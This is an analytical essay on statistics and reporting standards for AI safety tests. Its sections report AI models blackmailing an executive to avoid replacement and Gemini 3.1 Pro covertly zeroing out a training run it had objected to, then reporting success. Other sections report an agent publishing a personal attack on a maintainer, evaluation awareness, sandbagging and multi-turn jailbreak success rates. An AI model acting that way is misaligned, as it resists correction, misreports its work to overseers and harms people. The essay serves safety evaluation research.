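Chance cannot explain a rate this high, though Sacks's figure of 200 sounds like a complaint about multiple comparisons. If all 200 prompts had a true blackmail rate of 80%, each would have about a four-in-a-million chance of producing blackmail in at least 96 of 100 runs, and the chance that at least one of the 200 would do so is below 0.1%. After a Bonferroni correction for 200 prompts, the one-sided lower bound on the winning prompt's rate is still about 84%.

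That correction is too simple for a search in which each prompt depended on earlier answers. The results on other companies' models are better evidence, because the team had not tuned the prompts to them. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta both attempted blackmail in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o's rate was only 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was zero until the team's small addition to the prompt raised it to 12%.

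The number of revisions matters for a different question, which is how often models would blackmail people in actual use. Let *w*(*s*) be the share of real deployments in which situation *s* arises, and *r*(*s*) the blackmail rate in that situation. The overall rate is

Σ *w*(*s*) × *r*(*s*), over all situations *s*

The study precisely measured *r*(*s*) for a situation the team chose because *r*(*s*) was high, but it did not measure *w*(*s*). If one deployment in a million resembled this one, and models never blackmailed anyone elsewhere, the overall rate would be just under one in a million. A thousand more runs of the same scenario would not change that, because they all belong to a single cluster.

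Sacks is therefore right that the search limits what the study can show, but he overstates two other points. Blackmail was not the only possible result, since a model could simply accept its replacement, and the 16 models' blackmail rates ranged from 0% to 96% in the same scenario. The claim that the models were only following instructions fits some of them better than others. Without an assigned goal, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero, but Opus 4's fell only to 86%. Critics also pointed to a line in the instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. One critic reported that the self-preservation behaviour depended on that line, but Lynch replied that it persisted without it.

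Anthropic acknowledged that real deployments would usually offer more options, and that putting so many important facts close together may have encouraged the model to use them all.

It isn't clear whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the rate of blackmail. In another experiment, the team asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% when it stated that it was in an evaluation. A more realistic scenario might therefore produce more blackmail. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its behaviour, and Anthropic draws no firm conclusion from the difference.

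### The comparison with ape language

A month after the study, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised the wider field of research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected striking examples, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

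Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, or that the researcher had to browse the web for the model because it could not.

Summerfield's team also finds control conditions missing or too weak. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when instructed to, and right answers otherwise. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. To separate the behaviour from the threatening scenario, the team suggests giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but give it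 information that another is better. If the model wavered there too, wavering over an order to shut down would be less alarming.

Their third complaint is that testers build elaborate fictional scenarios that encourage bad behaviour and then report the behaviour as scheming. They accept that one of their examples, the blackmail study, shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals little about how often models would do so in less contrived situations.

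This last criticism applies best to the blackmail study. The team ran each scenario 100 times per model and published its code, so the study does not rest on an anecdote. A control condition also shows that the threat or the goal conflict caused the blackmail within this scenario. To learn how much the closed-off alternatives contributed, a tester would need another control that kept the threat but let the model appeal to the chief executive.

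Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that scheming would be so dangerous that any sign of it should count. They answer that higher stakes don't make the evidence stronger, and that weak claims damage the credibility of safety research. A developer can still take precautions on weak evidence, as OpenAI did with Astra, without calling it strong.

### Hubinger's three purposes

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. But he argued that the controls a study needs depend on its purpose:

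- A study of propensity asks how likely a model is to attempt something in practice. Controls are essential here, because a tester can produce almost any propensity by asking for it.
- A study of capability asks whether a model could do something if it tried. One demonstration may be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident, though controls guard against testers who overestimate what they saw.
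- Red-teaming looks for failures in a safety process, such as the training that is meant to make a model harmless. Controls matter least here, because one counterexample refutes the claim that the model always follows its specification.

Hubinger counts the blackmail study as red-teaming. On that view, the 200 revisions are not an objection, because red-teaming tests whether any scenario can produce the behavior, however many attempts it takes to find one. He also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic had admitted only in supplementary material that the scenario was artificial, and Anthropic's main report does say so prominently.

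The distinction between red-teaming and measuring propensity is sound, but Anthropic does not keep to red-teaming in its report. It ranks 16 models by blackmail rate and writes that most of them "showed at least some propensity to blackmail". The rates are useful for comparing conditions within the scenario, such as how often models blackmail with and without the threat or the goal. A reader who quotes 96% as the rate at which Claude blackmails people is treating a red-teaming result as a measurement of propensity.

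The rule that sets the threshold determines which purpose applies. If the rule said that a model must never attempt blackmail, a breach would be an existence claim, and one verified attempt would prove it, however long the search took. If the rule limited the rate of blackmail in ordinary use, the tester would need a sample of ordinary situations, and the blackmail study would be almost no help.

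### The 2026 follow-up

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) thought up situations in which an agent's failure would be harmful, simulated them with an automated auditing tool, and reviewed the transcripts by hand. They then ran each scenario that had produced a compelling failure 20 times per model. Alongside their results, they clearly advise caution about the rates, because they aimed the search at failures and tailored details to the models they were working with.

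One scenario is set in a fictional AI laboratory, where the project lead has overruled an agent's objection to a training run that would remove some of a model's internal representations of introspection. In the featured transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the procedure's data with zeros so that the run would finish without removing anything. It reported a successful run and disclosed the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

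Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs. It hid what it had done in 11 of these and told the team in the other eight. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, an undisclosed backup. The other ten models showed no covert sabotage in 200 runs, though most sometimes intervened openly.

The difference between 11 in 20 and none in 20 is too large to attribute to chance, even with 12 models to choose from. The search may still have contributed to it, because it concentrated on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Tuning did not guarantee covert sabotage, however, since Opus 4.5 showed none. For each of the other ten models, 20 runs without covert sabotage give a 95% Wilson upper bound of about 16% on the rate, and another version of the scenario might have been more likely to elicit it. Lynch and colleagues call the results local evidence and "not a broad model ranking".

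The second scenario confirms that a ranking would mean little. The founder of a failing company asks an agent for help that amounts to covering up a payment to himself. Grok 4.3 had one of the lowest rates of unauthorised intervention in the laboratory scenario, at 3 in 20, but it tampered with the company's records in 19 of 20 runs here, compared with 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who searched for only one kind of failure could have named either model as the more dangerous, depending on which kind.

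Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to tell whether suspicion caused the sabotage.

The follow-up also mentions an incident that weakens Sacks's claim about the absence of real cases. After a volunteer who maintains public software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This happened outside a test, though it was not blackmail, and one incident is little evidence about rates.

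### Why testers have to search hard

A tester who sends each request only once, to avoid any suspicion of fishing, will often underestimate the danger. Attackers rarely give up after one refusal, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* points out. They rephrase, adopt a persona and escalate gradually.

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could adapt. CFO Dive reports that success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% for conversations. The order of the models also changed. According to Cisco, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, while the range for the Claude models rose from 2.19%–3.64% to 11.16%–16.20%.

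Conversations may succeed more often than single prompts partly because they include more attempts. If each prompt has a 2.74% chance of success, at least one of ten independent prompts would succeed 24% of the time. To show that adapting to the answers raises the success rate, a tester would have to give the single prompts as many tries as the conversations had messages. An attacker gets the extra tries whether or not adapting helps, so the higher figure is still more relevant to a rule about misuse.

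Anthropic now argues against relying on single prompts. Its *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that a claim about safety is "only as sound as the eval behind it". The company also warns that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of its examples, given in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner, and no single question reveals the purpose.

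Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently each time, and failing the tested model if any response in the conversation is inappropriate. This rule suits a test of safeguards, but it produces an any-of-*K* rate, where *K* is the number of responses. If each response independently had a 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 5% of five-response conversations and 18% of twenty-response ones, so two developers could compare their results only if their conversations were equally long.

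Testers can underestimate a model even without an adversary. In one of the 2026 follow-up's experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 labeled transcripts, and the team counted how often it gave a label it had reason to know was wrong. The rate was 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 74.4% with a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit had cut off some runs before the model answered.

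The gap is larger in research on hacking. Google DeepMind reported a 29% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of school-level hacking exercises. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reached 95% with ordinary prompting, tools and several attempts. They also used newer models, so better elicitation accounts for only part of the difference. Still, treating 29% as the limit of what such systems could do would have proved badly wrong within a year.

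Researchers can separate elicitation from progress in the models by training models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reports that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. The models already had the ability, but an ordinary test would have missed it.

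Companies sometimes acknowledge that their tests may understate a model's abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic under-elicited the model so badly on this test that the company lacked confidence in the result. He recommends assuming that future models have the ability, which is a reasonable precaution but not evidence that they do. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also says that a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

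### Duties to elicit

Some rules require developers to search. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate models that pose systemic risks. Under the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, they agree to minimise under-elicitation, for example through better scaffolds, more computing power and further training. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could achieve and how people are likely to use the model.

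Company policies have set similar standards. Tests under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework are meant to approximate the full capability that an attacker in its threat model could extract, so they use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. The version of Anthropic's scaling policy replaced in February 2026 called for testers to account for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

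A company that has accepted such a duty cannot dismiss an outside tester's search just because it was long. But the duties do not justify unlimited searching, because they tie the effort to a realistic attacker or to expected use. They also apply mainly to the company's own assessment of risk, where an overestimate leads to unnecessary precautions. An outsider who accuses the company of a breach needs to show that the result meets the terms of the rule.

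### Matching the search budget to the rule

Elicitation becomes fishing when the tester contributes more to the result than the rule allows. That contribution can be effort, so the search budget has to be realistic for the attacker or user named in the rule. GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users and needed less than 12 hours per chatbot, which a determined amateur could easily manage. Testers could justify months of expert work under a rule about state-backed hackers, but not under one about accidental harm to ordinary users.

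This criterion is hard to apply when the rule doesn't specify a type of user. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, for example, give no number of attempts. The criterion can also mislead when the rule specifies a type of user but not how many there are. Suppose that one in 50 of the prompts people naturally write for some task gets past the safeguards. One person who tries once will probably fail, but if a million people try once each, about 20,000 will succeed. A tester who needed 50 tries has therefore found a kind of prompt that many users would write. But if the tester reached the prompt through 50 refinements, each depending on the last, few of those million people might ever write it.

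The criterion also doesn't fit the blackmail study, which had no attacker. Its agent met the threatening situation during ordinary work, so the relevant comparison is with the situations that agents meet in practice. Anthropic considered the study's exact scenarios unlikely but thought that similar ones would become more probable as companies deployed more agents. Researchers could test that prediction with records of real deployments, but not by counting prompts.

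### What the prompt supplied

A tester can also supply the dangerous content in the prompt. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) contrasts naming the capital of Laos unaided with picking Vientiane from a list where the other options, London, Paris and Rome, give the answer away. Similarly, a prompt that contains most of a working attack and asks the model to fix a typing error shows little about whether the model can build attacks.

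To check, the tester can remove the suspect material and run the prompt again. If the prompt then fails, the tester can give the same material to a weaker model or to people without AI to see how much the tested model adds. A prompt may still include any helpful information that a realistic attacker could look up.

Whether a prompt may order the behaviour depends on whether the claim is about capability or propensity. Most self-replication experiments told the model to copy itself, which is legitimate in a test of capability but would make the result of a propensity test worthless. The blackmail prompts did not tell the model to blackmail anyone, and Opus 4 still attempted it in 37% of runs when instructed not to, so obedience cannot fully explain the behaviour.

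A prompt can push a model towards an act without mentioning it, and there is no sharp line between pressure and instruction. Anthropic's scenario had a deadline, a secret and no apparent alternative. We learn more by removing one source of pressure at a time than by arguing over whether all of them together amounted to an order. The threat-only version removed the assigned goal, and the results differed greatly between models.

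### Rewording the prompt

If a result depends on an accident of wording, it should disappear when somebody else words the same request differently. The most convincing test of the blackmail study came from a critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had called the work "deeply, offensively unserious". Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario to be more realistic and to give the model less reason to distrust its replacement, but Opus 4 still often misbehaved to preserve itself. The rewrite was quick and informal, but Nostalgebraist had expected the opposite result, which removes the usual suspicion that the tester chose the wording to get the desired answer.

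The notice that asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation had a larger effect. It did not forbid anything, but with it the blackmail rate over all 500 runs was at most about 30%, compared with at least 86% in the versions without it. The exact figure depends on the 13.8% of runs in which the model did not state a view. The blackmail rate was therefore less sensitive to changes in the story's details than to a prompt to reflect on the story.

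A result can fail this test and still be real. A jailbreak may rely on one exact string and stop working if a single word changes, but an attacker can copy the string, so the relevant test is whether it keeps working on new requests. A rewording can also change the question, as the explicit instruction to allow shutdown did in Fangcun's tests of the DeepSeek model.

The labelling experiment in the 2026 follow-up shows how hard it can be to tell elicitation from fishing. Claude Mythos Preview had to label transcripts in which another model refused its operator's instructions, and the prompt warned that the correct label would help train such refusals away. It gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. With a stricter definition of the labels, that fell to 6.7%, although in most of the remaining calls the model gave no usable label. A critic could fairly call the original finding an artefact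 of a vague definition. Lynch's team could fairly answer that many real grading systems have vague definitions, and that under the same vague definition, reversing the stated consequence also cut the figure to 16.7%.

An effect that persists when the prompt is paraphrased may still depend on a contrived plot. Ten paraphrases of the same plot all keep whatever made it unusual, so getting the same result from each shows only that the exact wording did not matter. Whoever rewrites the prompt should also change the story, and should not know which details produced the effect.

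### Reporting the effort

Even an honest tester's search can look like fishing if readers have to discover its size for themselves. Anthropic said in its report that it had tuned the prompts, and Lynch gave a rough number at the time, so Sacks did not expose anything hidden. But other people repeat the 96% without mentioning the search. The size of the search belongs in the same sentence as the result, as in "96% in a scenario that took hundreds of revisions to find".

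Reporting the number of prompts tried does not make an unrepresentative scenario representative, and the number gives only a rough estimate of the effort needed. Suppose that each new prompt independently has the same small chance of working, and the first success comes on the 200th try. The best estimate of that chance is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Another tester might have succeeded on the tenth try or failed after a thousand. The number is even harder to interpret if the tester learns from each attempt, because later prompts should do better than early ones. Several independent searches by people of similar skill would give a better estimate of the effort needed than an exact account of one search.

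The skill used in a search matters as much as the number of prompts. An expert who needs only five prompts may be drawing on ten years of experience, while a script can send 10,000 variations overnight at little cost. A report should therefore give the hours spent, the people's expertise and the computing cost as well as the number of prompts.

### The winning prompt in the dispute

The rule in the hypothetical dispute covers any prompt an ordinary user could write. Suppose the successful prompt asks for the banned task in everyday language and gives a false professional reason, but supplies no part of the solution. The tester may ask for the task, because the rule is about whether a prompt can get the model to complete it.

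An independent team tests whether it took a professional to write the prompt. The team describes the prompt's basic idea in one sentence to ten people who have never tested AI models. Each person writes a prompt, and the team runs each one once on the same 20 task variants. Three of the prompts never succeed. The other seven succeed in 38 of their 140 combined runs, or 27%, the same rate as the tester's prompt after the experts' review.

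This shows that ordinary users can write such a prompt once they have the idea. The overall rate of 19% does not help the developer, because the rule is based on the best prompt, not the average. The tester can't count the 27% as a second confirmation either, because it excludes three prompts based on their results and comes from variants the tester had already used.

The developer can still argue that ordinary users would not think of the idea. The team could check by giving another group the task with a realistic time limit but no hint. If several of them also invented a professional excuse, the tester's 50 prompts would look like a reasonable substitute for what users do anyway. The 500 unexplained runs complicate that conclusion. If they were part of the search, the tester needed 1,500 runs to find the prompt, rather than the 1,000 the report disclosed.

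## Recording the evidence and ruling on the claim

The tester in the dispute published a success rate and two run counts. Everything else relevant to the accusation came later, from server logs, an expert review, a control model and ten volunteers. A tester who keeps a full record from the start can fit nearly all of it on one page.

### Nine entries for the record

| Entry | In the dispute |
|---|---|
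| Exact claim | One prompt gets banned tasks done in more than 20% of runs, on average over a family of tasks |
| Search budget | 50 prompts with 20 runs each, plus 500 unexplained runs; hours unknown |
| Dropped prompts and tasks | 49 prompts, and five task variants with no successes in 50 runs |
| Trial unit | The task variant: 20 variants with ten seeds each |
| Counts | 200 runs, 60 flagged, 54 verified |
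| Interval | One-sided 95% bounds of 14.9% and 39.1%, if runs of the same variant correlate at 0.5 |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | None needed for a single test on new variants, unless the 500 runs include another such test |
| Scorer error | Experts rejected 6 of the 60 flagged runs; nobody reviewed the other 140 |
| Controls | Five searches of a model just within the limit raised four alarms; nobody repeated the confirming run on it |

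Without the first entry, the two sides can argue about different claims. The tester's 30% was an average over 20 variants, so the regulator should judge a claim about a family of tasks.

Declaring the trial unit takes one sentence, and the choice of unit can change the result. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, has 480 prompts, made up of 20 versions of each of 24 scenarios. The paper calculates one rate per scenario and bases its main error bars and comparisons on those 24 rates.

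*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes scoring how well an outsider could use a test's logs to reconstruct each decision in it, and reporting the weakest score beside the headline result. In the dispute, the 500 unexplained runs are the weakest part of the record.

### STREAM, Kaur's template and the NIST drafts

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting the full standard.

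On elicitation, a developer must at least list the prompting, sampling, tools and scaffolds it used, the model version, and the safeguards that were active. For full credit, it must also describe how it designed its prompts and give the temperature and the limits on time or tokens. On statistics, the minimum is a confidence interval or standard error, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Developers should also report whether they checked an automated scorer against people or another scorer, what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance.

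A developer could meet all 28 STREAM criteria without disclosing how many prompts the team tried and dropped. In STREAM's model answer on elicitation, testers keep the best of five responses and retry low-scoring questions up to three times with different prompts. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it would inflate a success rate because testers retry only the questions with low scores.

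The model answer on uncertainty gives a score of 47.3% over ten runs of a benchmark, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs would by itself produce an interval about that wide, so the example seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the dispute, the choice of task variants is the larger source of uncertainty.

Kaur's template has 22 entries and is for tests that found no dangerous outputs. Its statistical requirements are stricter than STREAM's. Testers must report the trial unit, the exact counts of trials and dangerous outputs in that unit, the correlation between related prompts, and the success rates on positive and negative controls. They must also state the smallest effect the test could detect, which they have to choose beforehand. On elicitation, they have to report little more than whether they used a fixed set of prompts or an adaptive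 campaign. An accuser would also have to replace the template's upper bounds with lower bounds.

| Entry | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Method of elicitation | In detail | Type of procedure |
| Number of dropped prompts | No | No |
| Trial unit | Numbers of questions and runs | Yes |
| Allowance for related prompts | No | Yes |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | No | No |
| Scorer error | Agreement with people or another scorer | No |
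| Control models | No, but a human or other baseline | Positive and negative |

The gaps in both columns are understandable, because STREAM deals with benchmarks, whose questions are fixed, and a tester who finds nothing has no successful prompt to select. But an accusation based on a prompt search needs to include the missing entries.

The control entry needs a false-alarm rate as well as a detection rate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models the chance that an audit catches a fault and acknowledges that its measure has no penalty for false reports, so an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

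*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft focuses mainly on what models can do, and commenters from Princeton asked NIST to make reliability an objective too. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation and to add guidance on tests used for certification.

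A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. They illustrate the method with 22 AI models on three benchmarks. A third document, a draft from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

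Apart from Kaur's template, most of this guidance does not cover adversarial search. STREAM excludes red teaming, and AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Testers who search for a dangerous output therefore have the least guidance on reporting, although their results are the most susceptible to selection effects.

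### How far system cards comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they invited each company to dispute the scores. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. On their highest-scoring benchmarks, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met 5 of 19.

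No report gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. Readers therefore could not tell how hard the developer had searched, or whether it had decided before seeing the results what would count as crossing the threshold.

In one of the cases, an apparently minor detail, the answer format, determined whether a test showed a difference between two models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When they had to identify every correct answer, which was harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

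Three reports from 2025 are a small and dated sample. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found it had got worse. It adds that system cards often mention outside testers without describing their methods. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, and no information on how related the trials were. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also found systematic gaps when it applied a common format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models.

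STREAM would not cover many of the tests in system cards even if every developer followed it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other kinds of test, Epoch AI found too little information to interpret the results.

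A complete report may still describe a different model from the one the public uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) checked nine providers for a verifiable link between the model each one serves, the version in its safety report, and the content policy for that version, and found no complete link at any of them. An accuser and a developer could therefore both report honest results on different versions, so a tester should record the model identifier and date of every run.

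The record should also include the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes replacing a single safety score with a grid that has one score for each combination of benchmark and deployment set-up. In its tests, a scaffold that splits a job into parts and combines the answers lowered the safety rate on one benchmark by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model.

Some cards already include a sentence that prevents a false claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* warns that the company chose difficult test prompts and that the error rates do not represent average use. SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, writes that it did not systematically check whether jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards.

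### Disclosing a search without publishing the prompts

A working prompt for a dangerous task can be as harmful as the answer, but knowing how many prompts the tester tried gives an attacker little help. Instead of the prompts themselves, the tester can publish a table that lists each prompt's code number, general type, date, and number of runs and successes. Mindgard and GAO could probably have done this for their chatbot tests without revealing a technique.

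McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the details that have to stay private to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. In a prompt search, the body should rerun the winning prompt and check the tester's table against the full log. Its statement should specify what it checked, because "we reviewed the method" could mean anything from reading a summary to repeating the test.

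A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the log when the search ends, to prove later that nobody has edited the log since. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly recover a long log from it. Anyone who later receives the log can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This doesn't prove that the log was complete, so the institute still has to compare the log with the provider's bill.

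*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of public disclosure for assessments carried out inside AI companies: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. An accusation needs at least a summary with the nine entries. The paper assumes that the developer sees the full findings before publication, which is fair and lets the developer fix the problem. In a dispute, the institute should save the evidence and rerun the prompt before sharing the findings, since a fix may make the result impossible to reproduce.

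### How the cost of a mistake sets the proof required

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, and the regulator has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed crossing. Acting costs (1 − *P*) × *F* on average, because it is a mistake only if there was no crossing. Doing nothing costs *P* × *M* on average. The regulator should act when doing nothing would cost more:

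*P* × *M* > (1 − *P*) × *F*

Dividing both sides by *M* and by 1 − *P* gives

*P* / (1 − *P*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of a crossing, so the regulator should act when those odds exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of a missed crossing. Kaur derives the same rule for a company deciding whether to release a model.

Suppose the regulator in the dispute can order a temporary filter on requests for the banned task, or sanction the developer. The table's figures for the harm from each error are invented. A needless filter annoys some users for a few weeks. Failing to order a necessary one leaves the public exposed. A wrongful sanction does lasting damage to the developer, while failing to sanction a real breach mainly weakens deterrence if the filter is already in place.

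| Decision | *F* | *M* | Odds needed | Probability needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Temporary filter | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Sanction | 20 | 1 | 20 | 95% |

The confirming test, done after the experts' review, had 54 successes in 200 runs. Allowing for the correlation between runs, that result is about 1.5 times as likely if the prompt's true rate is 30% as if it is exactly 20%. A regulator who started with even odds of a crossing would end with odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. That is far above the probability required for the filter but far below that required for the sanction, so the data justify only the filter.

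A more sceptical regulator, who put the probability of a crossing at 10% before the run, would put it at about 14% afterwards and should still order the filter. Only a regulator who was already over 93% sure could justify the sanction, and the run would then have contributed very little to the verdict. The comparison with a rate of exactly 20% favours the developer. If a compliant prompt would more likely have a rate of 15%, the ratio rises to about 5, which is still too low to justify a sanction if the regulator started at even odds.

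The rule depends on accurate costs, and *M* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If the filter stopped only half of the misuse, *M* would fall to 5 and the odds needed would double to 0.2. The sceptical regulator's odds are about 0.17, so that regulator should no longer order the filter. The regulator should also set the costs and starting odds before seeing the result, since anyone could adjust them afterwards to get the verdict they prefer.

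### The ruling on the dispute

The claim that the model can complete the banned task stands. Experts verified 54 outputs, and one would have been enough.

The tester has not established that the prompt's rate exceeds 20%. The verified rate is 27%, but its lower bound is 14.9%. Restricting the claim to the variants in the test would not change this ruling. The tester ran 25 variants, and over all of them the rate is 21.6% and the lower bound is about 19%. The lower bound would be about 23% for the 20 variants the tester kept, but that figure leaves out five that never succeeded.

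The developer has not shown that the model complies with the rule either. The upper bound on this prompt's rate is 39%, and the rule covers every prompt that an ordinary user could write. Given the costs above, the regulator should order the temporary filter, refuse the sanction for now, and commission a new test.

An independent team should freeze the prompt and the scoring rule, write 250 new task variants from a description of the family that both sides accept, and run the prompt once on each. The team should use the version of the model that the tester accused, without the new filter. Experts should review all 250 outputs without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Both sides should agree in advance on what each result will mean:

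- With 62 or more successes, the prompt is over the limit. A prompt at exactly 20% would get this many about 4% of the time, and one at 27% would do so about 80% of the time.
- With 39 or fewer, this prompt is within the limit, though another might not be.
- With 40 to 61, the question remains open, and the regulator needs a larger test or has to drop the charge.

Because none of the tester's own runs would count, the 500 unexplained ones could no longer affect the measured rate.

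The tester's best remaining argument is that the rule refers to "a banned task", which could mean one particular task. Seven verified successes in ten runs on a single variant would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 25 variants. With a correlation of 0.5, some variants succeed nearly every time, so the tester very probably has such a result already. This would be a different claim from the one the tester made, and the tester would be adopting it after seeing the data. But if the regulator accepts that reading of the rule, the team can easily test the new claim by running the best variant 50 more times, and 16 successes would prove the breach.

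The developer's best argument is that the five dropped variants had no successes in fifty runs, so the 20 remaining variants may be the easier part of the family, which would make 27% too high. The objection that ordinary users would never think of the prompt's false professional excuse is weaker, because the rule covers prompts they "could write", and most of the volunteers thought of it with a hint.
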